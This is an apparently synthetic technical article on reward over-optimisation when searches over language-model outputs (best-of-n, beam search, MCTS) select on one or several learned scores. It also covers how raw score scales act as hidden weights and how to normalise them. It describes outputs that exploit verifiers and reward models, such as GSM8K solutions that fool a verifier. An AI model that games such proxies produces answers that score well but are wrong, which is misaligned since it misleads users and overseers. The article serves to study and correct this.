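# Reward over-optimisation when a search over language-model outputs combines several learned scores

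## How search with learned scores works and how it over-optimises

Reward over-optimisation is the loss of real quality when a system selects too hard on an imperfect measure of quality. It can occur wherever a program maximises a learned score. A common case is search over the outputs of a language model, in which a program generates many candidate answers to one question, rates each with a learned score, and keeps whatever rates highest. Often the program adds up several scores. Each score only approximates what the user wants, so a search that compares enough candidates will eventually find some that score well for reasons other than quality.

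### Sampling answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives that token's probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The simplest way to generate text is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that this need not yield the most probable answer. In stories or dialogue, it also tends to produce awkward, repetitive sentences, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). A worse problem for a search is that greedy decoding gives the same answer each time, so a search instead draws each token at random, in proportion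 to its probability. The temperature setting, which divides the logits, controls how random the draw is. If two tokens have logits 2 apart, the more probable one is about 7 times as likely to be drawn as the other at temperature 1, and about 55 times as likely at temperature 0.5.

### Reward models

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number. People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade one in isolation, so the training data consist of pairs with a human choice attached. The Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, connects the choices to scores:

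P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert derives the formula by assuming that each item has a hidden positive strength and wins in proportion to it. The score is the logarithm of that strength.

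To train the reward model, engineers typically take an existing language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points below. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. This method is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built this way from a 72-billion-parameter language model and treats its output as "a proxy metric" for quality.

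Where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics, a model can instead learn to predict correctness from labelled solutions. Such a model is often called a verifier. If it scores only the finished solution, its score doesn't show which step was wrong. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, so a search can drop a solution partway through instead of generating the rest. Its training labels mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert notes that a correct step is not necessarily on the right path, so a step that is true but doesn't help solve the problem can still get the top score.

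Step scores are also riskier to maximise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes process rewards as harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier to exploit if they are badly specified. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts a PRM, which is a learned model with its own biases, with a trustworthy check of the final answer, which is hard to exploit.

### Three ways to search

Best-of-n is the simplest method. The program samples n answers independently, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The n answers form the candidate pool, and n measures the search pressure, which is how strongly the search selects on the score.

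Beam search selects among partial solutions as it generates them. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes it as alternating expansion and pruning. The program holds k partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, scores the results, and keeps the best k. With k = 4 and eight continuations for each partial solution, it compares 32 candidates at each step and scores about 300 over a ten-step solution. It permanently discards a promising partial solution that gets one low score early on.

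Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can go back. Rémi Coulom introduced it for computer Go, and it later became a core part of the Go program AlphaGo. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, explain that the version for language models drops the opponent and simply looks for a good sequence of steps. The program grows a tree whose nodes are partial answers, and it repeats four phases:

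1. Selection: starting from the root, walk down the tree, choosing one child at each node, until reaching a leaf.
2. Expansion: sample some possible next steps from the language model and add them as new nodes.
3. Simulation: play the answer out from there and score the result.
4. Backpropagation: pass the score back up the path, updating the average value and visit count of every node on it.

The usual rule for the selection phase is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. It picks the child j with the largest value of

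average value of j + C · √(ln N / N_j)

where N counts the visits to the parent, N_j counts the visits to the child, and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglected children. Suppose a parent has had 20 visits. Child A took 15 of them and averages 0.6, while child B took 5 and averages 0.5. With C = 1 the totals are 1.05 for A and 1.27 for B, so the search tries B, the less explored option. With C = 0.1 they are 0.64 and 0.58, and the search stays with A. Nothing in the rule knows what units the scores come in. Multiply every score by 100, leave C at 1, and the bonus practically vanishes.

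### Proxy, gold reward and the winner's curse

A proxy reward, or proxy, is a computable score used in place of the quality one wants. Gold reward is whatever measure of true quality an experiment uses: a checked answer, human labels, or a much larger reward model. Over-optimisation happens when a search selects so strongly for a high proxy score that gold reward stops rising, or falls, while the proxy keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

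Over-optimisation is partly a statistical effect. Suppose several answers all have a true quality of zero, and a score adds to each an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each score averages zero, but the highest of three averages 0.85, the highest of ten 1.54, and the highest of a hundred 2.51. The search picks the answer with the most favourable error, which is no better than the others. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect in business decisions. The older name, the winner's curse, comes from auctions, where the top bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the analogy to best-of-n.

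Real candidates also differ in quality, so we now let quality vary too, again with a spread of 1. The score, which is quality plus error, then has a spread of about 1.41, and the best of a hundred scores 3.55 on average. Gao and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the winner's lead divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances. The variances are equal here, so the winner's true quality is about 1.77, half its score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for the overstatement, for a fresh set of test data, as the error's share of the variance, times the spread of the scores, times the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. Here that is 0.5 × 1.41 × 2.51, or 1.77 again.

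This result is disappointing but not harmful, since a quality of 1.77 is still much better than the zero expected from a random pick. Gao and colleagues note that with errors of this kind, more selection always increases gold reward. Gold reward can fall only if the errors follow a different pattern, for instance if they are larger among bad answers than among good ones.

Suppose right answers score 2 on average with a spread of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a spread of 2. In a pool of five right and five wrong answers, the best right answer averages 3.2 and the best wrong one 2.3, so a search that picks the highest score usually picks a right answer. With a hundred of each, the best right answer averages 4.5 and the best wrong one 5.0, so the search now tends to pick a wrong answer, even though the average wrong answer still scores far below the average right one. *Tail Competition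 Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) bases its theory on this competition between the upper tails of the two score distributions. One of its results is that when scores are normally distributed and those of incorrect answers vary a lot, accuracy can decline as the number of samples grows.

The errors are also not always random. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model learns to reward length, even in answers far longer than any it trained on, where extra length adds nothing. A search for high scores therefore favours these overlong answers.

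Pass-or-fail checks have a similar problem. If a checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, 95% of the answers that pass are right on a problem that the language model solves half the time, but only 17% are right on a problem that it solves once in a hundred tries. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in practice. When human experts rechecked answers that had passed a verifier, the share of false passes grew with the number of attempts the model had needed to get a first pass.

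### An early sighting: the GSM8K verifiers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) contains one of the early reports of over-optimisation in language models, but discusses it in only a few lines. The paper's main aim was to improve OpenAI's GPT-3 models at school arithmetic. For this, the team assembled GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve, and set aside 1,000 for testing.

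Their method was best-of-n with a learned verifier. They first trained a generator on the worked solutions, for only two passes over the data because its solutions became too alike with longer training. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, so some solutions with bad reasoning were labelled right. They trained the verifier on these labels to estimate, after every token, how likely the solution is to be correct. At test time, the generator produced 100 solutions per problem at temperature 0.7, and the solution the verifier scored highest became the answer.

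With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the worked solutions. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the verifier helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size.

Then they varied the number of solutions per problem. The accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter system rose as the number grew to 400, then began to fall. Since the search returns the highest-scoring solution, a bigger pool can only raise the winning score, so the proxy kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. They attribute the fall to the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighing the benefit of searching further.

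Cobbe and colleagues suggest this explanation but do not test it directly, though other results in their paper are consistent with it. A large generator with a small verifier beat a small generator with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse heuristics. The verifier was also trained on 100 solutions per problem, so a search through many more would reach rarer kinds of solution than most of those in its training data. Letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer also helped. A solution that fools the verifier can rank first on its own, but it needs other top-ranked solutions with the same answer to win a vote. The best number of voters was three to five in a pool of 100 solutions and about 30 in a pool of 3,200.

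They settled on 100 solutions as the default, which captured most of the benefit with modest compute. The turning point at 400 is specific to one verifier and one generator, so it can't be assumed for other systems. GSM8K now has little room left to measure improvement, because *AgentV-RL* (2026) lists 95.4% for best-of-128 with a 7-billion-parameter PRM selecting the solution.

### Why use several scores

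If one proxy misses something, an obvious remedy is to add another that catches it. Khalaf and colleagues doubt that a single reward model can capture varied human preferences and still score outputs accurately where safety requirements conflict. *Lecture 8*, from the website of Lambert's book, describes human preferences as having many dimensions, which the usual training reduces to one number.

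The probability a language model assigns to its own text is a decent guide to fluency, but a fluent solution to a reasoning problem can be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore gives a form of beam search that ranks each partial solution by its log-probability plus a constant times a learned estimate of correctness. Two learned scores can also be combined, with one rating the steps already written and the other estimating the chance of finishing from there. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) suggests that using both during the search may help when they catch different failures. In both cases, the hope is that when one score overrates an answer, the other will not.

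Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning*, guide MCTS with three scores: how far a large model's predictions diverge from a small model's over a step, the log-probability of the step, and the model's answer when asked whether its own answer is good. They complain that earlier systems often added such scores directly, although their magnitudes differed and nobody had checked their distributions.

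## Working out what a sum of raw scores selects for

When a program adds several scores and keeps the candidate with the highest total, only the gaps between totals matter. With scores R_i, weights w_i and total S = Σ w_i R_i, the gap between candidates a and b is

S(a) − S(b) = Σ w_i (R_i(a) − R_i(b))

A score influences the choice through its spread, meaning its standard deviation over the candidate pool. Its level has no effect, because adding 1,000 to one score for every candidate leaves the gaps between candidates unchanged. A score that runs from 1,000.00 to 1,000.01 therefore has almost no influence, while one that runs from −5 to +5 can decide the choice.

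Two scores can have the same range but different spreads. *SCORE* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) steers a text-to-audio generator with two scores. CLAP rates how well the sound matches the prompt and runs from 0 to 1. PQ rates production quality from 0 to 10, with most values between about 5 and 7. Dividing PQ by 10 gives both the same range, but their means and variances still differ a lot. *SCORE* removes both differences by converting each score to a z-score (the score minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation). When a program simply compares candidates' totals, only the division can change which candidate it chooses, because subtracting the means shifts every total by the same amount.

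### How much each score contributes

The variance of the total splits into one term per score, because Var(S) = Cov(S, S) = Σ w_i Cov(R_i, S). Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive if candidates with a high R_i tend to have high totals. Dividing each term by the whole gives the share of score i:

share_i = w_i Cov(R_i, S) / Var(S)

The shares add up to 1. If the scores are uncorrelated and all the weights are 1, each share is that score's variance over the sum of the variances, so a score's influence grows with the square of its spread. Two uncorrelated scores with spreads of 10 and 1 have shares of 99% and 1%.

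For normally distributed scores, the shares also describe how much of the winner's lead comes from each score, just as the variances of quality and error split the lead in the simple model of the winner's curse. In a pool of 100 candidates whose scores have spreads of 10 and 1, the winner is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the first score and only 0.25 above it on the second. With equal spreads, it would be about 1.8 above the mean on both, which is probably what a designer who adds the two scores intends.

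A score's share can also be negative if candidates that do well on it tend to have low totals. The search then selects against that score, even though the designer added it with a plus sign.

The formula can mislead because it describes the whole pool, while a search takes only the top of it. Suppose one candidate in a thousand earns a bonus of 100, and the only other score has a spread of 10. The formula gives the bonus a share of about 9%, but a candidate with the bonus wins in nearly every pool that contains one.

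### The three scores in SC-MCTS*

Gao and colleagues test their tree-search system, SC-MCTS*, on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles in which a model must plan the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. The system's three scores have very different spreads because of how they are defined.

The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a large and a small language model. Let P be the large model's probabilities for the next token, Q the small model's, and M the average of the two. Then

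JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum over all tokens of P · log(P/M). The divergence is 0 when the models agree completely and, with logarithms to base 2, can't exceed 1. If the large model gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the small one gives them 50% each, it is 0.15. Gao and colleagues average it over the tokens of a reasoning step. (Their printed formula actually divides by the length of the whole text, prompt included, which looks like a slip. Taken literally, a 500-token prompt before a 10-token step would shrink the score about fiftyfold, and its influence on a raw sum would shrink with it.)

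The idea comes from contrastive decoding, which favours text that is much more likely under a large model than under a small one. Gao and colleagues found the plain difference between the two models' logits unstable as a score, and suspected that this was because it is unbounded. The divergence is bounded, but it stays the same when the two models are swapped, so a high value shows that the models disagree, not that the large one is more confident in the step.

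The second score is the log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer. No term can be positive, so each extra token lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, and the score has no lower bound. If every token has a probability of 0.7, a 10-token answer scores −3.6 and a 20-token answer −7.1. That gap of about 3.6 comes from length alone, and it is more than three times the largest possible gap between two divergence scores. Selecting by the raw sum of the two scores will therefore often amount to selecting for short answers. The effect is weaker if the extra tokens are highly predictable, as in a stock phrase, because such tokens barely lower the score.

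For the third score, self-evaluation, the program asks the model whether its answer is correct or good and sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in the evaluation. If the evaluation is a single "yes", a score of −0.2 means a probability of 82%, and −1.5 means 22%. This score also has no lower bound, so its spread can be large in a pool where the model is nearly sure that some answers are wrong.

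Consider three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Divergence | Log-likelihood | Self-evaluation | Raw sum | Sum of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −12 | −0.2 | −11.8 | +1.04 |
| B | 0.10 | −6 | −1.5 | −7.4 | −1.35 |
| C | 0.25 | −9 | −0.6 | −9.35 | +0.31 |

B wins on the raw sum. It has the lowest divergence and the worst self-evaluation of the three, but it leads A by 6 points on log-likelihood, while A leads by only 1.6 points on the other two scores combined. The share formula gives log-likelihood 136%, divergence −7% and self-evaluation −29%. Searching on this sum therefore amounts to searching on log-likelihood and selecting against the other two scores.

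Adding the z-scores instead reverses the order, putting A first. For log-likelihood, the mean is −9 and the standard deviation is 2.45, so A gets −1.22, B gets +1.22 and C gets 0. The divergence z-scores happen to be the exact opposites (+1.22, −1.22 and 0), so those two scores cancel and self-evaluation alone determines the order.

The example shows that the units of the scores act as weights in a raw sum, but not that A is the better answer. B wins if the log-likelihoods are multiplied by any weight above 0.35, C wins between 0.18 and 0.35, and A wins below 0.18. Adding the raw scores amounts to choosing a weight of 1, and people who do it usually don't realise they are making a choice.

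### Did earlier systems add raw scores?

Gao and colleagues complain that earlier systems added mismatched scores, and they name only RAP. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP, short for Reasoning via Planning. One language model proposes each step and predicts the resulting situation, and MCTS searches over the results. That paper's description of RAP supports the complaint for at most one of RAP's three main tasks.

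In that task, Blocksworld, RAP uses two rewards, the log-probability of the move and a reward that grows with the number of goal conditions the new arrangement meets. The paper doesn't give a formula for combining them. *LLM Reasoners*, a later paper from the same group (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), describes the same two rewards and doesn't give one either. A log-probability and a count of goal conditions have no common unit, so if RAP simply added them, the criticism is fair.

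One of the mismatches was deliberate, though. When a plan meets all the goal conditions, RAP gives it what the paper calls "a super large reward". This rare bonus outweighs everything else so that the search selects the plan. That is sensible if the goal check is right, but RAP checks the arrangement that the language model predicts, not one computed by a simulator. A wrong prediction could therefore give the bonus to a failed plan, and a longer search has more chances to find such a plan.

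Whatever its formula, the combination worked far better than either reward alone. Hao and colleagues report a success rate of 88% on Blocksworld with both rewards, 46% with log-probability alone and 21% with the goal reward alone. Adding self-evaluation as a third reward raised it to 91%. A combination can therefore be useful without being standardised. They did not try a rescaled version, so we can't tell from these figures how much the mismatch in scale lowered the success rate, if at all.

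On GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, RAP doesn't add at all. It takes a weighted geometric mean of two scores:

r = r₁^α · r₂^(1−α)

Here r₁ is the model's own estimate of how helpful a sub-question is, which RAP defines as a probability. The other score, r₂, is the model's confidence in its answer to the sub-question. RAP measures this confidence by sampling several answers and taking the share that agree with the most common one. Both scores therefore lie between 0 and 1.

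If scores are multiplied instead of added, doubling r₂ for every candidate leaves their order unchanged, but adding a constant to r₂ can change the winner. The reverse is true of a sum. Suppose one candidate scores 0.9 and 0.2 and another scores 0.5 and 0.4. The second has the higher product, 0.20 to 0.18. If 1 is added to every candidate's second score, the first wins by 1.08 to 0.70. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the share formula still applies with log r₁ and log r₂ in place of the scores. In a product, a score close to zero almost rules a candidate out. Z-scores can't be used this way because two negative ones multiply to a positive number, so a candidate that is bad on both counts could win.

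For the third task, logical reasoning on a benchmark called PrOntoQA, RAP in its original form uses only self-evaluation, so there is nothing to mismatch. (*LLM Reasoners* adds the likelihood of each step for this task.)

The other half of the complaint, that nobody analysed the scores statistically first, is better supported. Hao and colleagues say they chose their combinations by heuristics and exploratory experiments. They did compare several afterwards, and their GSM8K results are a reason to be careful about adding scores. On the first 300 problems, adding log-likelihood to the confidence score raised accuracy from 35.0% to 37.3% with one search iteration, but lowered it from 44.7% to 42.3% with ten. When they pooled the answers from the ten iterations, adding log-likelihood lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.3%. These are differences of 7 to 14 problems, so the pattern could partly be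 noise. They argue that likelihood is a good guide when steps are short and follow a fixed form, as in Blocksworld, but that unimportant tokens disturb it in free-form sentences.

### When units matter even for a single score

Best-of-n on one score avoids these problems because it uses only the order of the candidates. It selects the same candidate after any strictly increasing change to the score, such as multiplying it by 100, adding 7 or taking its logarithm. A tree search also uses the scores' numerical values, so these changes can alter its result.

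MCTS averages the scores of the answers below each node, so whether a program stores probabilities or log-probabilities can change where it searches. If two answers below one node score 0.5 and 0.5, and two below another score 0.9 and 0.2, the second node has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.50. With logarithms of the same scores, the first node has the higher average, −0.69 against −0.86.

The UCT rule adds an exploration bonus, C · √(ln N / N_j), to each child's value. Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025), in *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies*, show that choosing C is equivalent to rescaling the values, because dividing every value by C and setting the constant to 1 leads to the same choices. If C is far too large for the values, the search visits all children about equally, and if it is far too small, the search follows the child with the highest current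 value. The effect of C depends on its size relative to the gaps between siblings' values, since a constant added to all of those values again cancels.

Raw log-likelihoods make the second failure likely. Suppose a node has two children whose values stay at −6 and −12, and let C be 1. After ten visits, nine to the higher-valued child and one to the other, their bonuses are 0.51 and 1.52, which closes only about 1 point of the 6-point gap. Because the bonus grows with the square root of a logarithm, the parent would need roughly four quadrillion visits before the search chose the lower-valued child a second time, whereas SC-MCTS* runs ten iterations per problem.

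To isolate the effect of the constant C, Gao and colleagues ran plain MCTS on Blocksworld with log-likelihood as the only score and compared accuracy at different values of C. They concluded that RAP's constant was "too small to function effectively". In their example trees, the search with the original constant keeps revisiting old paths, many of them dead ends, while the search with their larger constant tries new nodes. In their ablation, the better constant added 5.3 percentage points.

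This tested RAP's constant with a different reward, since RAP's own Blocksworld search also uses the goal reward. It also doesn't show which constant is right for SC-MCTS*, which searches on a sum of normalised scores. The three scores are nearly uncorrelated (all below 0.15 in size), so with equal weights the sum of their z-scores has a spread of about 1.7, whereas raw log-likelihoods may have a spread of several points. The constant did help in the ablation, which used the normalised sum. But Gao and colleagues warn that it may need re-tuning on new datasets. It may also need re-tuning after any change to the scores.

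The original analysis of UCT gives no ready-made exploration constant for such scores. Schmöcker and colleagues point out that it assumes total rewards between 0 and 1, and that rewards between a and b require multiplying the constant by b − a. A log-likelihood has no lower limit, so b − a is infinite unless the program sets a minimum score.

A program can instead set C from the values it finds. According to *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree search outside games, several groups rescale values by the lowest and highest seen so far in the tree. A single outlier, such as a candidate scoring −60, would stretch that range so far that the search explores almost at random. Schmöcker and colleagues recommend setting C to twice the standard deviation of all the values in the tree. This did better than the existing rules across a wide set of planning problems and board games, but they did not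 test it on language models. In the two-child example, this rule would set C to 6, and the weaker child would get its second visit right after the tenth.

The rule that Schmöcker and colleagues found most often in the literature sets C to the child's own value, which would work very badly here. Log-probabilities are negative, so the bonus becomes a penalty, and it is largest for the children that the search has visited least. Using the absolute value makes the bonus positive again but gives the biggest bonuses to the worst children. In both versions, the level of the score matters, not just its spread.

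A score's level also matters wherever a program compares the score with a fixed number. SC-MCTS* stops and returns a solution once a node's value reaches a threshold, so adding 5 to every score makes it stop sooner. With raw log-likelihoods and a threshold of 0.9, it never stops early, because log-likelihoods can't rise above zero. Its pseudocode also starts the best value seen in a simulation at 0. If the program keeps the larger of the old and new values, a search on log-probabilities will report a best value of 0 every time.

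The backpropagation step in SC-MCTS* also uses fixed numbers. It values a path by adding up the rises in value from node to node and subtracting 0.1 per node for length. It also subtracts half of each fall, up to 0.05 per fall. These numbers suit a measure of progress that climbs from 0 to 1, such as the paper's example sequence of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75. If the values were log-likelihoods, a fall of 3 would subtract the same 0.05 as a fall of 0.1, and the length penalty would have almost no effect.

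Finally, many searches add up step scores along a path, and paths differ in length. *LLM Reasoners* describes a wide range of reasoning methods as searches for the path with the highest accumulated reward. If a four-step path averages 0.6 per step and a six-step path averages 0.5, the totals are 2.4 and 3.0, and the search selects the longer path. Subtracting 1 from every step score changes the totals to −1.6 and −3.0, so the search selects the shorter path. For this reason, Schmöcker and colleagues claim only that a constant shift is harmless in problems of fixed length. RAP avoids the problem in its arithmetic and logic tasks by averaging the rewards of future steps instead of adding them.

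For a path sum, subtracting the mean in a z-score can change which path ranks highest. With raw log-likelihoods, every extra step lowers the total, so the search favours short paths. With z-scores, an average step adds zero, which removes this bias, but only if the program subtracts a mean that is right for the steps it is comparing.

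## Choosing the outputs on which each score is measured

A program that rescales scores using their mean and standard deviation must first choose the set of outputs on which to calculate them. It could use answers to many different prompts, answers to the current prompt only, partial solutions at one depth of the search, or only the candidates it is about to compare. The same answer can have a z-score of +2 relative to one of these sets and −1 relative to another.

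When a program adds scores and compares answers to a single prompt, the scores' means cancel, so the chosen set of outputs mainly has to give the right spread for each score.

### Pooling all prompts

The option that takes the least compute is to score a few thousand past answers once, compute one mean and one spread for each score, and use those values permanently. But a reward model can shift all its scores for a prompt by a constant that varies between prompts.

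Bradley–Terry training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, as Lambert notes. The two answers in a training pair normally belong to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own zero point. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits the training data equally well for any function c. The value of c on a given prompt is therefore a by-product of how the network happened to learn.

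Each score is therefore a constant for the prompt plus a deviation for the answer, and over a pool of many prompts the two variances add:

pooled variance = variance of the constants + average variance within a prompt

Suppose the constants have a standard deviation of 5 and the scores for answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1. The pooled standard deviation is then √(25 + 1), or about 5.1. When a search compares answers to one prompt, the constant cancels, but the program still divides by 5.1, so the candidates' z-scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.2. A second score with a standard deviation of 1 and no such constants keeps its full standard deviation. By the share formula, the first score then contributes 4% and the second 96%. Each would have contributed half of the raw sum, so standardising caused the imbalance in this case.

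Real per-prompt constants seem to be smaller than those in the example. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports that differences between prompts account for 0.34 to 0.65 of the variance in reward-model scores, compared with 0.96 in the example. At those levels, pooled z-scoring shrinks the standard deviation within a prompt to between 0.81 and 0.59, and a second score without constants contributes 60% to 74% of the within-prompt variance. That imbalance is worth correcting, but the first score still has a substantial effect. If both scores have the same between-prompt share, both shrink equally and their balance doesn't change.

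A search may still do worse than these figures suggest. They come from collections of rated responses, and a search that samples all its candidates from one model at a low temperature probably gets more similar answers, so the spread within a prompt is smaller. Log-likelihood also varies between prompts, because some call for longer answers. One-line answers might score around −5 and essays around −300, and a spread pooled over both doesn't match the spread within either group.

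Pooled statistics also go out of date. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines reward variance for a particular prompt and language model, as a measure of how far apart the reward model scores the outputs that language model is likely to produce. The variance therefore has to be measured again when the language model is replaced or the reward model is retrained. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compares the scores that ten identically trained reward models give the same answers. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance of the preferred answer's score ranged from 3.8 on chat prompts to 5.1 on safety prompts, or a standard deviation of about 2. Part of this disagreement may come from constant offsets that differ between models.

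### What the prompt's constant is worth

The training loss does not depend on the constant. Subtracting it everywhere changes nothing in best-of-n on one prompt, but can do harm when a program compares answers to different prompts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on data selection, where the task is to keep the best 30% of a pool of answers to hundreds of prompts. They subtracted from each score the average score of 12 separately generated answers to the same prompt, which preserves the ranking within every prompt. On HelpSteer, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, this lowered the average rating of the kept answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six of their main reward models. The most affected model lost about three-quarters of its gain over random selection.

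The reason is that some prompts have better answers overall. About a quarter of the variance in the human ratings lay between prompts, and the raw scores partly reflected it. The subtraction changed between 23% and 50% of the selection, and for every model the answers added had lower ratings than those removed. The per-prompt constant therefore carries some information about answer quality, even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine it.

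Training can also make each prompt's constant meaningful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At 1.7 billion parameters, models trained with it chose answers rated 0.12 points higher than those chosen by models trained without it, but they ranked slightly fewer pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly (75.3% against 76.1%). Comparing answers to different prompts would also make the constants comparable, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require annotators to compare answers only within a prompt.

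Subtracting the prompt's mean from a score can mislead a search when it needs an absolute judgement, such as when to stop or which of several prompts deserves more samples. An answer that passes a threshold of +1 is only better than usual for that prompt, so a wrong answer can pass if every answer so far is wrong. It is safer to use the original score for these decisions and the rescaled one only for choosing among candidates.

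### One prompt at a time

Measuring the spread on answers to the current prompt removes the effect of the constant completely, but there may be few answers to measure. For normally distributed scores, a spread estimated from n answers has a relative error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 35% for 5 answers, 18% for 16 and 7% for 100. A sum of two z-scores depends on the ratio of the two spreads, so errors in both affect it. If the scores are independent, that ratio is typically off by a factor of 1.8 with 5 answers, 1.3 with 16 and 1.1 with 100. Scores with occasional extreme values require more answers for the same accuracy.

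Best-of-n already generates these answers, so the statistics require no extra generation. A search that needs the statistics before it starts must first generate reference answers, 12 per prompt in the set-up of *Poolwise*. The source of the reference answers also matters. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six references from a single model, Qwen, instead of twelve from two models, the average rating of the kept answers fell by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points.

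Z-scoring within each prompt has a second problem, which more samples don't solve. Suppose the language model solves an easy problem every time, and a verifier gives 16 correct solutions scores between 0.97 and 0.99. Those differences are probably noise, but z-scoring stretches them until they count as much as differences between right and wrong solutions would on a harder problem. A small spread can mean that the candidates are about equally good, and per-prompt scaling removes that information.

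A middle course is to subtract each prompt's own mean and then pool the deviations. With N answers to P prompts, this gives

within-prompt spread = √( Σ (r − mean for its prompt)² / (N − P) )

The constants cancel, so the example with a pooled spread of 5.1 gives 1, as it should. Only 25 prompts with 5 answers each are enough for an error of about 7%, because N − P is 100. Each score gets one fixed divisor, and a score that barely varies on an easy prompt stays unimportant there. For a search that adds scores, this is probably the best default. It does less well if the spread differs between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality, as with log-likelihood and answer length. (If a single score falls into separate clusters, one spread may not describe it at all, a case that region normalisation addresses.)

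### One depth at a time

Partial solutions at different depths raise the same problem as outputs for different prompts. Suppose each step adds −3 to the log-likelihood on average, with a spread of 1, independently of the other steps. The candidates then have a mean of −3 and a spread of 1 after one step, and a mean of −27 and a spread of 3 after nine. Pooling equal numbers from depths one to nine gives a spread of 8.1, nearly all of it from differences between depths. Dividing the log-likelihoods by 8.1 would reduce the spread to 0.12 at the first step and 0.37 at the ninth, so log-likelihood would count three times as much at the ninth step as at the first.

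Beam search compares partial solutions that have the same number of steps, so separate statistics for each depth suit it. With 32 candidates at a step, the estimated spread of each score is accurate to about 13%. Including earlier prompts, with the within-prompt formula applied at each depth, makes the estimate more accurate, but a ten-step search then needs ten sets of statistics, and few solutions may reach the last steps.

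Choosing the outputs is harder in MCTS, because a node's value averages the scores of all the nodes below it, at several depths. Subtracting each depth's mean can then remove real progress. Suppose a PRM's average score rises from 0.5 at the first step to 0.8 at the sixth because the search has abandoned the bad starts. An average first step and an average sixth step would both get a z-score of 0, although the sixth is much more likely to lead to a right answer. Deep nodes are also scarce, so a search of ten iterations, like that of SC-MCTS*, may visit some depths only a few times, and the score statistics change as the search runs.

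### When a losing candidate decides the winner

The last option is to measure each score only on the candidates in the current comparison. This needs no stored data and adapts to any prompt, depth or language model. But the choice between two candidates then depends on which others are in the comparison.

Take min–max scaling, which maps the lowest value in the pool to 0 and the highest to 1. Three candidates, A, B and D, have two scores each, and later a fourth, E, joins them:

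| Candidate | First score | Second score | Total without E | Total with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| B | 8 | 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| E | 9 | −10 | – | 0.90 |

Adding output E to the pool changes the winner from B to A, even though E itself comes last. Each lead is divided by the range of that score in the pool. A leads B by 2 on the first score, which has a range of 10 with or without E, so A's scaled lead is 0.2 in both cases. B leads A by 0.3 on the second score. Without E, 0.3 is the entire range of that score, so B's scaled lead is 1. E stretches the range to 10.5, which reduces B's scaled lead to 0.03.

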